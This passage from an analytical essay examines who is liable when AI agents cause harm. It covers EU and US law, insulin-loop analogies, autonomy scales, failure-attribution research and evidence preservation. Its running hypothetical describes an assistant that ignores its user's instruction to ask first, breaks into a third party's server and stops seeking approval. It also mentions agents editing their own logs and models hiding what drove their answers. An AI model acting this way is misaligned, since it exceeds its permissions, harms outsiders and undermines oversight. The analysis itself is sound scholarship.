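Showing that harm was foreseeable does not establish the intent that the statute requires. Someone who should have realised that an agent might break into a server has been careless, and someone who knew of the risk and ignored it may have been reckless, but neither necessarily intended the break-in. The statute also allows some victims to sue, but they too must prove a violation, so a lack of intent can prevent compensation as well as punishment.

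Under criminal law's innocent-agent doctrine, a person who wilfully causes a blameless intermediary to commit a crime is guilty of that crime. Mukherjee and Chang consider AI an ideal example of such an intermediary. The doctrine would apply to a user who told an assistant to break into Z's servers, but not to Alice, who told hers to ask first.

They would also let courts infer intent from the goal a developer built into its system. A system designed to get around copyright protection could show an intention to infringe, while a broad goal that foreseeably leads to harm would suggest only recklessness or negligence. OpenAI wanted its models to exploit security flaws in the test targets it had given them. On the published facts, it is hard to infer from this that OpenAI intended them to enter Hugging Face's systems. The June alert also concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. Senators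 Hawley and Murphy's bill would avoid the problem of proving intent by asking what a developer should have known.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Delangue's statement would make a prosecution harder, though the statute requires intentional access, not malice. It would do little to weaken a negligence claim, because Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to cause damage and could rely on the warnings OpenAI's staff saw in May and June.

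## Who answers when an agent changes after release

A developer can test an agent only as it exists before release. By the time the agent harms someone, the developer may have replaced its model, a deployer may have trained it on company records or given it new tools, and its user may have added instructions to its memory. These changes form a slower loop than the one within a task, because they affect how the agent behaves weeks or years later. Each party can now also argue that someone else's change introduced the fault.

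In product liability cases, courts traditionally judged a product by its condition when it left the factory. If a garage later fits the wrong brakes, the carmaker is not to blame. This rule makes sense when the maker loses control of the product on the day of sale, but a company that runs an agent on its own servers can change it every night.

### What stays under the maker's control

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers such changes. This is the strict-liability law that would make Company Y the manufacturer of Alice's assistant, and it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (as corrected in May 2026). Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to continue learning. According to the recitals, if a product's design lets it start behaving in ways nobody expected, its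 maker should still answer for the harm that results. Recitals only guide interpretation, so a victim would still have to establish a defect, but a developer would struggle to argue that someone else was responsible for what its agent had learned.

A manufacturer cannot rely on the defence that a defect probably arose after release if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification within its control. A manufacturer has control if it makes a change itself, consents to somebody else's change, or keeps the ability to supply updates, as nearly every company that runs an agent over the internet does.

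The recitals give the example of a smart television whose maker presents it as including a video app, although the owner must download the app from another company. If the app is defective, the television's maker is liable alongside the app's maker. Y would likewise be liable for a defective calendar tool that it presented as part of its assistant, even if Alice added the tool a year later. Y would not count as consenting merely because it made a connection technically possible, recommended certain brands or did not forbid others.

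Under the Directive, a manufacturer that controls a product is liable if the lack of a necessary safety update makes the product defective, although the Directive does not require anyone to issue updates. If Y learned that assistants like Alice's were breaking into servers and did nothing, it could not defend itself by showing that hers had seemed safe when she signed up. It would have a better defence if it had supplied an update and she had not installed it. Supplying an update does not by itself prove that the old version was defective.

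Control also affects the development risks defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered. For the defence to apply, the defect must have remained undiscoverable for as long as the manufacturer controlled the product, including after release. A developer that keeps running an old agent therefore has to keep up with what researchers and other companies discover about agents.

### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

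Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and supplies it or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. Product-safety law may define which changes are substantial. Where it sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Teaching a customer-service agent a shop's refund policy would probably not qualify, but training it to run a boiler probably would.

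The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product the modification did not affect. Supplying a product or putting it into service counts only when done as part of a commercial activity, so a consumer who customises an assistant for use at home does not become its manufacturer.

According to the Directive's recitals, an AI system's own learning can amount to a substantial modification, and the product then counts as newly released on the day it changed. An assistant first sold in 2025 might therefore come under the Directive after a large enough change in 2027. A court would probably struggle to identify that day if the agent had learned a little from every conversation.

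### The AI Act's change of provider

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but it determines who must meet safety requirements and answer to regulators, not who compensates victims. The Act calls the company responsible for a system its provider. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or other third party can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one that remains high-risk, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

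Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to filter job applications. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not retrained the model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model, meaning trains it further on its own examples, does not always become the modified model's provider. Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who must ensure compliance after these smaller changes, so possibly nobody will update the model's documentation.

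When a high-risk system changes provider under the Act, the original provider loses that role. It must still help the new provider, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The Directive is better for victims because the original manufacturer remains liable for a defect that existed before the modification, so victims may have two companies to sue.

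Changes that the provider planned in its initial assessment do not count as substantial under the Act. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. He also finds the rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to agents, because an agent may start doing high-risk work even if no one deployed it for that. For example, an office assistant asked to tidy a folder of job applications might rank the candidates. There is still time to clarify the rule, since the obligations for listed uses such as hiring do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

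### How an insulin loop works

Automated insulin delivery raises many of the same questions, and regulators have had years of experience with it. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to stop their blood glucose rising too high, but an overdose can make it dangerously low. In an automated system, a sensor estimates the patient's glucose, an algorithm uses the readings to calculate a dose, and a pump delivers it. Later readings show the effect, and the algorithm adjusts the next dose. If the sensor reads too high, the system will deliver too much insulin even when the algorithm and pump are working correctly.

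The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the algorithm as a device in its own right and sets out the requirements in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). The maker must supply clinical data and show that the intended users can operate the device safely. The algorithm may connect only to sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this kind of use, unless the agency accepts an alternative. Treatment must remain safe when a connection fails, and the device must record commands, malfunctions and alarms. The maker must also have a safe way to update the software.

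One such system, the Omnipod 5, can run as an open loop in manual mode or as a closed loop in automated mode, according to the FDA (2025). If the algorithm receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, the user gets no more than a preprogrammed background dose until a valid reading arrives, according to a summary published by Innolitics.

The FDA also requires a plan that divides responsibility between the algorithm's maker and the makers of the connected devices for reporting injuries, handling complaints and investigating what went wrong. Nothing suggests that Y, the model developer and the tool provider had agreed on a similar plan before Alice's assistant broke into Z's servers. Such a plan would settle who has to explain an accident, but not who has to pay compensation for it.

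### Changes approved in advance

Medical device makers often need to file a new FDA submission before making a significant change, which is awkward for software that improves every few months. In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve planned changes in advance, according to RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this approach to devices with AI-enabled software. A plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects.

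Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans and wants to retrain it twice a year. Its plan might specify which new scans to use, require the software to find at least 95 per cent of known tumours in every age group, and rule out any update that fails. The FDA has to authorise the plan before the company makes any change under it (RAPS, 2024). The company can then release each update that follows the plan without a new application. Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

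A similar plan would help courts deal with agents. If the developer followed its plan, a court could ask whether the planned tests were good enough. If the developer skipped those tests, that would be strong evidence of carelessness. But a plan is useful only if it is specific. A developer that reserved the right to "improve performance" could call almost any change planned, so someone independent would have to review the wording.

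### Loops that patients built

Some patients connected insulin pumps and glucose monitors with open-source software instead of waiting for an approved system, because they were unhappy with the commercial products or insurers limited their choices, according to AJMC's *FDA Issues Warning on Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas*. The FDA had generally approved the separate parts but had not tested or cleared them for use together, as the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019) explains.

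In May 2019 the FDA warned against such systems after a patient suffered an insulin overdose that required medical attention. The patient had used an authorised sensor with an unauthorised device that ran its own algorithm to convert the sensor's signal into a glucose value, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019). MD+DI reports that an unauthorised automated system delivered the insulin. The sensor's authorisation did not ensure that the whole loop was safe.

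One overdose does not show that home-built loops were more dangerous than the alternatives. The diabetes charity JDRF responded that a growing number of people had benefited from them and that most people with type 1 diabetes did not reach their glucose targets. A ban might have prevented some overdoses while leaving other patients with worse glucose control.

Holding anyone liable would also have been hard if every part had worked as its maker intended. Under the European Directive, a sensor's manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it possible. Volunteers who supply free software are exempt. Someone who assembles an agent at home from a free program and several companies' tools is in a similar position, except that the agent may harm a stranger.

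### An agent updated by its developer

Suppose Y replaced the model in Alice's assistant a week before the break-in. Y's harness requires her approval for any action whose risk the model rates at seven or more out of ten. The old model would have rated entering a server without permission at nine, but the new one rates it at six, so Alice never receives a request for approval. The new model may be better at most tasks, and the harness works as it did before.

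Schnurr describes the same problem in a hypothetical hospital. A supplier updates software that scores patients' risk before surgery, making the scores more accurate for elderly people. Another company's system raises alarms on the ward based on those scores, and it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Perhaps neither system, considered alone, has undergone a substantial modification.

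Alice's assistant should be a fairly simple case, because Y chose the new model and controlled the combination. Under the Directive, Y therefore could not argue that the defect arose after release. The model developer might also be liable if its model was defective, but Y should have tested the two parts together. Y could set a standard for any model it connects and refuse one that fails, as the makers of insulin algorithms do for sensors.

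### An agent fine-tuned by a deployer

Suppose a landlord fine-tunes a general-purpose agent to control the heating in 200 flats and rewards it for saving energy. The agent learns to turn the heating off in flats that appear empty. During a cold spell the pipes freeze and burst, ruining the tenants' furniture. If the developer did not foresee this use in its risk assessment, the landlord has probably made a substantial modification.

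Whether the landlord becomes the manufacturer also depends on the developer's consent. If the landlord downloaded the model and trained it without involving the developer, the change was probably outside the developer's control. But many developers sell fine-tuning as a service. A developer that accepts the landlord's data, runs the training and returns the modified model can hardly deny that it consented, so it may remain liable as the manufacturer. It could protect itself by allowing fine-tuning only for stated purposes and checking what customers submit. The landlord could still be liable under national law for its own carelessness.

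If the landlord does become the manufacturer, it will struggle to prove that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect. An engineer can replace a pump without touching the glucose sensor, but fine-tuning a model for one task can change how it behaves on others. The best evidence would be a comparison showing that the original model made the same mistake, which the landlord could obtain only if it still had access to that model.

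### An agent shaped by its user's instructions

The Omnipod 5's closest equivalent to a stored instruction is its exercise setting, which reduces insulin delivery and temporarily sets the glucose target to 150 mg/dL. The user decides when to turn it on, but the maker decided what it does and could test it beforehand. An assistant's memory, by contrast, usually accepts any sentence the user writes.

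If Alice had stored the instruction "don't wake me", her assistant might have treated it as permission to act alone at night. Y should expect ordinary instructions like this and make the assistant wait until morning. Storing "never ask me, and do whatever it takes" would be much more careless, particularly if she knew the assistant had broken rules before. Even then, she would not become its manufacturer under the Directive, because she was not acting commercially. If the assistant was defective and harmed someone else in a way the Directive covers, her carelessness would not reduce the compensation Y owed.

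The assistant creates some memories itself. After Alice had approved twenty requests in a row, it might note that she always says yes and stop asking. Y designed the assistant to draw such conclusions, so Y should be responsible for this one. Showing Alice the note would help only if she was likely to read it and could understand its consequences.

### Where the comparison fails

An insulin algorithm controls the dose of one drug and works with a short list of sensors and pumps, so its maker can test what happens when a reading is wrong or missing. A general AI assistant may use thousands of websites, and any of them can change without the developer's knowledge. The FDA's rule on cleared devices would suit an agent that moves invoices between two known systems, but it would make a general assistant almost useless.

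The people at risk also differ. A patient who builds an insulin loop mainly endangers themselves and may reasonably prefer that risk to poorly controlled diabetes. Z and the people whose data leaked had no such choice and did not benefit from Alice's errand, so the argument for letting patients experiment does not justify making strangers bear the losses.

Approving changes in advance is also harder for agents, because a developer that replaces the whole model may not know what new abilities the replacement will have. The developer could instead promise to limit what the agent does. For example, Y could promise that no future version of its assistant will run commands on a server without the owner's authorisation, and test every new model against that limit before customers receive it.

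## Which properties of the feedback loop can be measured

A rule that makes liability depend on how well an agent corrects itself is of little use unless a court or regulator can measure that. Researchers have proposed scales of autonomy for agents, but these mainly measure how involved a person is, which is easier to observe than how the agent responds to feedback.

### Levels based on the user's role

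*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by what the user still has to do, much as the SAE levels sort driving automation by the driver's role. At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work and can take over any part of it. At Level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences. At Level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for something important. At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The developer chooses the level, so the same model with the same tools could run at any of the five.

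The levels depend on when the agent consults its user, not on how well it notices and repairs errors in between. Two Level 4 shopping agents may both ask before paying and then order the wrong size, but one notices and cancels while the other reports success. Alice had told her assistant to ask before any high-impact action, which nominally made it a Level 4 agent, but on the night of the break-in it behaved like a Level 5 agent.

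Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate. To find that level, testers would first give the agent tasks with no help, then allow more help until it succeeded often enough. This comes closer to measuring self-correction, since an agent that repairs its own errors needs less help. But the test counts only whether the agent completes its tasks. An assistant that booked a class by breaking into a server without help would score as fully autonomous, the same as one that booked it lawfully without help.

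### Scores from the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score agents by inspecting their code without running them, which is cheaper and avoids harm during the test. They looked at applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Their scale covers the actions an agent can take, the environment it runs in, how its interactions are organised, how often it consults a person and how easily people can observe it. Some of these are simple settings. For example, an AutoGen agent can be set to ask for human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never.

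Three researchers scored ten applications and gave seven the highest autonomy score for human involvement, meaning the agents never consulted the user. Their overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was only 0.30 on the actions an agent could take, partly because developers can add their own tools. Such low agreement is a serious weakness for a legal scale, because an agent's possible actions largely determine how much harm it can do.

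Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting code cannot capture how an agent's actions change its surroundings and so alter what it does next, which is the closed loop. An inspector could have learned from the code whether Company Y's harness blocked unapproved commands, but not whether the model would disregard Alice's instruction when the booking stalled.

### Four groups of properties

The properties that might matter to liability fall into four groups, depending on the evidence they require.

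| Question | Examples | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What does the loop allow? | Permissions, approval points, limits on retries and time, stop conditions | Settings |
| What happened in this run? | Actions, error signals the agent received, steps between human inputs | The trace |
| How often does it happen? | Rates of error detection, recovery and harmful action | Repeated runs |
| Why did the agent do it? | Whether it mattered that Alice was asleep | No reliable source |

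Settings are the easiest properties to check. A limit of five retries is either in the configuration or not, so a statute could require one without defining autonomy. IMDA's account of autonomy also relies partly on settings, such as whether people approve intermediate steps or only the result. But settings show only what the agent is allowed to do, and that range can be very wide.

A trace shows what the agent did within its settings. If Z's service returned an error and the agent's next command searched for a way into the server, the trace should list both events in order. Some errors leave no such record. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the consequences of a silent failure may appear only many steps later.

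The number of corrections in a trace is also ambiguous. An agent that corrects itself ten times may be good at spotting errors, or it may make a lot of them. To measure the share it catches, testers need to know how many errors there were, which usually means planting some and running the agent repeatedly.

### What a hundred re-runs can prove

Suppose investigators recreate Alice's errand, with Z's service down at midnight, and run the assistant 100 times. It breaks in on three runs. The best estimate of its break-in rate is 3 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. Only about 2.5 per cent of such experiments would produce three or more break-ins if the true rate were 0.6 per cent, and the same share would produce three or fewer if it were 8.5 per cent.

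Another assistant that broke in eight times out of 100 would have an interval of about 3.5 to 15 per cent, which overlaps with the first assistant's. If a law put the two assistants in different classes on this evidence, the difference might be due to chance.

A test with no break-ins also leaves the true rate uncertain. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no break-ins in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so 300 clean runs are still consistent with a rate of about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after *n* clean runs is 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, Y would need about 300,000 clean runs. A large developer could perhaps automate that many, but Z or a victim of identity theft almost certainly could not.

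The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the original errand. If Y has replaced the model since the break-in, the result describes the new model and doesn't show whether the old one was safe. If Z has repaired the flaw the agent used, there may be no break-ins even if the assistant tries every time, so investigators should count attempts as well as break-ins. For a similar reason, Feng and colleagues would require developers to renew an agent's certificate after a change to its tools or environment.

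The old system is hard to restore exactly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each state. The five copies always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files did not include the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed the differences.

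That experiment shows that agreement among copies is poor evidence that they match the original. It doesn't show that such a detail would decide whether an agent breaks into a server, because no language model took part and the final scores never differed. Exact replay may be impossible for a model that runs on its developer's machines. Investigators can estimate a rate without it, but they still need evidence that the restored system behaves like the old one on average.

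### Correction with and without outside feedback

Huang and colleagues titled a 2023 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested newer models on common sense, mathematics and programming, and found them increasingly capable of genuine self-correction, although each further round helped less.

How well a model corrects an error also depends on where the error seems to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a 2026 experiment, *The Self-Correction Illusion*, that presented models with identical wrong claims, either as the model's own thought or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from outside. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) had already named a "blind spot" in self-correction. These findings support having a separate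 agent review the work, and suggest that an agent's success at catching others' errors is weak evidence that it will catch its own.

Uncorrected errors can also make later work harder. In ChainSWE, a 2026 test that Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe, coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9 per cent when the testers restored a correct version before each bug, but only 36.5 per cent when they had to build on the code left by earlier fixes.

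*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of agents with and without outside help. Its agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a simulated online shop. The researchers collected 62 failures from which the agents seldom recovered. Another model then read each failed run and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to just before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue. As a control, they restarted the agent from the same point with its own original action.

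Without intervention, the agents succeeded in only 3.5 per cent of restarts, partly because the researchers had excluded failures that often resolved themselves. A single replacement action from the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control, but all 13 models were unable to fix the same five failures. An outside correction can therefore rescue many runs that an agent can't rescue alone, but the supervisor has to find the right moment to make it. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at explaining failures afterwards but the worst of five at intervening during a run, so a company can't treat a model's skill at diagnosing accidents as proof that it can prevent them.

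These results mean that no single figure can describe how well an agent corrects itself, because that depends on the feedback it gets. A coding agent gets a clear signal when a test fails, but Alice's assistant would have received no comparable signal from the break-in. A successful break-in returns the document the agent was looking for, so it looks like a repaired error from inside the loop. An agent can therefore score very well on recovery from obstacles and still be dangerous to third parties, whose losses produce no error message. Tests for legal purposes would have to count recovery and harm separately.

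### Finding the step that went wrong

After an accident, investigators already have a trace and want to know which step caused the harm. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled each run with its decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The researchers then asked language models to find that error.

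The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the exact step, and step accuracy fell almost to zero on the longest runs. Newer work has improved considerably on these results. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that traces how an error spreads from step to step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the internal signals of a small open model.

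| Correct answers on Who&When | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, longer runs | Step, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Liao and colleagues | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | – | 48% | – | 34% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model in each column | 67% | 52% | 82% | 39% |

The results in the table come from different portions of the benchmark, so small differences between them mean little. Even the best methods miss the exact step about half the time on short runs and more often on longer ones. They can help an engineer decide where to look first, but they are too unreliable to determine by themselves who is accountable.

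An agent's attempts to correct itself can make its original error harder to find. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover. Its failed attempts looked worse than the original click, so evaluating each step separately tends to identify one of them as the error. They call this downstream contamination. In Alice's case, an investigator might similarly settle on the command that opened Z's server and overlook the agent's earlier decision not to wait.

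Better records make it easier to identify the step that caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared traces that contained only the agents' outputs with complete traces that also included their inputs and the system's configuration. With complete traces, accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose from 17 to 30 per cent, and it reached 33 per cent when the investigating model could also re-run parts of the task.

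Some of the remaining disagreement is about responsibility, not fact. Suppose a writing agent invents a figure and a checking agent fails to catch it. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the invention, because it came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) selects the earliest mistake that contributed to the failure, excluding any that the agent later corrected. If different companies supplied the two agents, the choice of definition would decide which company appeared to be at fault. Lawyers should therefore choose a definition openly instead of adopting a benchmark's definition by default.

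Experts also disagree when they use the same instructions. The Who&When annotators were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 runs disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code. The paper argues that benchmarks understate models' ability by allowing only one right answer. This is a fair defence of the models, but it does little to help a court that has to assign percentages of fault.

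High scores can mislead too. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a later benchmark with one error inserted into each run. In two of its systems, a simple program that read each step's reasoning in isolation found 95 to 100 per cent of the errors. Models trained on the labels of one system scored almost perfectly, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, because the models had learned to locate the error by where the reasoning stopped.

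Most of these benchmarks also concern tasks that an agent failed to complete, but an agent can harm somebody while completing its task. *ATBench* (2026) comes closer to the legal problem because it covers unsafe runs. Its human annotators matched the final labels about 85 per cent of the time on what harm occurred and where the risk came from, but only 67 per cent of the time on how the agent had failed. The best model scored 16.5 per cent on how the agent had failed.

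The "responsible agent" in all this research is a piece of software. Finding that a web-browsing agent made the decisive error doesn't show whether its model, its harness or its user's instructions led to the error, and those may come from three different parties.

### From coincidence to cause

Even a careful reading of a trace cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found an example in a collection of attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, but this figure mostly reflects how the collection was built, since the attack was placed in a service response in 84.6 per cent of the tasks the researchers could classify. The figure is therefore weak evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

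A better test changes one thing and runs the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) goes back to a chosen step, has the agent choose again and measures how much the range of outcomes shifts. If replacing step 12 hardly changes how often the run fails, step 12 probably wasn't the cause. The method has so far been shown to work only on artificial examples whose causes its author already knew. *ReplayRCA* applies the same idea in an environment that can be restored perfectly, but nobody can restore the internet to its state when Alice's assistant acted.

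A successful repair also doesn't necessarily identify the cause of a failure. If a replacement action at step 40 saves the run, the run could still have been saved at that point, but the mistake that made the repair necessary may have come at step 12.

### Whether stated reasoning gives the real cause

The trace of Alice's errand may not show why the model acted, even though the model wrote that Alice was asleep and the class might soon fill up. Researchers test whether such text can be trusted by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models given a hint in the prompt frequently follow it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Some models also keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

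Another kind of test changes the model's written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in the reasoning, it probably did not depend on that reasoning. Results vary with the model and the task. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

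The text a model writes is more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the work, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also notes. This may help investigators decide which parts to trust. An agent that plans a complicated break-in probably has to write out much of the plan, so the plan is fairly good evidence of how it got in. But it could have broken in without writing down an excuse for not asking Alice, so that part of the text deserves less weight.

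A model's stated reasoning can greatly help an investigator decide where to look for an error, even if it is not the true cause of the model's actions. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from one set of failed runs, three leading models became 42 to 46 points worse at finding the error.

Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models as they processed failed runs. For one model, the classifier identified the faulty step in 48 per cent of the short runs, while prompting the model to name the step succeeded in at most 14 per cent. So a model's internal activity can contain information that its answers leave out. But Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, found that the usual internal signals distinguished the original error from other steps only to a limited degree. Outsiders also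 normally have no access to a commercial model's internal activity.

Investigators can test an agent's stated reason without trusting its trace. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should change only that thing, continue from the same state and compare the results. For Alice's assistant, this might mean 100 runs in which she is asleep and 100 in which she is awake and online. If it broke in 30 times while she was asleep and four times while she was awake, her absence clearly made a difference. If the two numbers were close, the stated reason probably had little to do with what it did. Either way, the runs would show how the assistant tends to behave when Alice is unavailable, but not why it acted as it did on the night of the break-in.

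## How courts obtain and test the evidence

An expert would need the assistant's settings, its trace and the version of the model it was using to re-run Alice's errand. The companies Z wants to sue hold all of these. Z must get the companies to preserve the records before they are routinely deleted, obtain copies, and find someone who can interpret them. If the records no longer exist, the case may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

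Z may not know whom to sue, because its server logs might show only that the intruder came from an address at a data centre. English courts can order a company caught up in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer, and American courts allow subpoenas for the same purpose. Both take time, and meanwhile Company Y may be deleting old traces every month.

### What companies have to record

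Carmakers are already required to record some data. An event data recorder stores the car's speed, braking and similar data for a few seconds around a crash, and the European Union has required one in every new car since July 2024. It shows what the car did, but not necessarily whether a person or the software was driving. United Nations rules on automated lane-keeping therefore require a separate log of each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or gives way to the driver's own steering or braking. German law requires similar records for automated driving and requires their deletion after six months, or after three years if the vehicle was in an accident.

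These records usually show who was in control, which is the most important fact under British and German traffic law. They do not show what the cameras detected or how the software classified it. In the Tempe crash, for example, a record of speed and braking would not have shown that Uber's system kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg.

The main recording duty for AI systems in general is in the EU's AI Act. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval. An assistant that books fitness classes is not high-risk, so the Act would not require Y to keep a trace of Alice's errand.

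Six months is also short because someone whose details leaked may not discover the identity theft for a year, and the EU's Product Liability Directive generally allows three years to sue from when the victim knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

A useful log of a closed loop would record what the agent observed as well as what it did, because nobody can judge a correction without knowing what prompted it. It would also include approval requests and the versions of the model and harness. The company should store the log somewhere the agent can't write to, since an agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own log.

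### The missing crash data in Benavides

*Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash, shows how much a case can depend on one file. At the time, Autopilot computers routinely uploaded crash data to Tesla's servers and then marked the car's copy for deletion, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. Tesla said during the lawsuit that it could not find the data from this crash.

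The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes The Washington Post's account, in which he examined a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents. Within minutes he found the crash data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. This shows that Tesla had the file, but not that anyone there hid it deliberately.

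The file, which Tesla called a collision snapshot, showed what the car's cameras had detected, including the young woman who died, according to the Post's report, reprinted by The Spokesman-Review. The hacker did not testify. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) explains that the data mattered because the car had correctly detected that it was heading off the edge of the drivable space, but Autopilot did not alert the driver and the automatic emergency braking did not activate.

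With only speed and pedal data, a jury would have seen a driver pressing the accelerator. The snapshot supported a different complaint, that the car had detected the danger but its software had not responded. In a closed loop, those are separate failures that a designer would fix differently.

The plaintiffs could recover the file because the car still contained a copy. When an agent runs on its developer's servers, a victim's expert has no device to recover data from, so the victim depends much more on what the developer keeps and hands over.

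### Discovery in American courts

In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's documents and data if they are relevant and the burden of producing them is proportionate to the case. This process, called discovery, is broad by international standards. Z could ask for the trace, Y's test results, and any messages in which Y's staff discussed break-ins. Y would probably object to handing over the model, and a judge might let only Z's expert test it, under conditions that protect trade secrets.

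A company must also preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Suppose Y deletes traces after 30 days. Z's lawyer writes on day 10, but nobody at Y turns the deletion off. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if Y failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the trace and nobody can replace it, the judge may order measures to repair the harm to Z's case, such as letting Z tell the jury what Y lost. The judge may instruct the jury to presume that the trace was unfavourable to Y only after finding that Y intended to deprive Z of it, not merely that Y forgot to stop the deletion. If the 30 days ended before Y had any reason to expect a claim, Z has no remedy under this rule.

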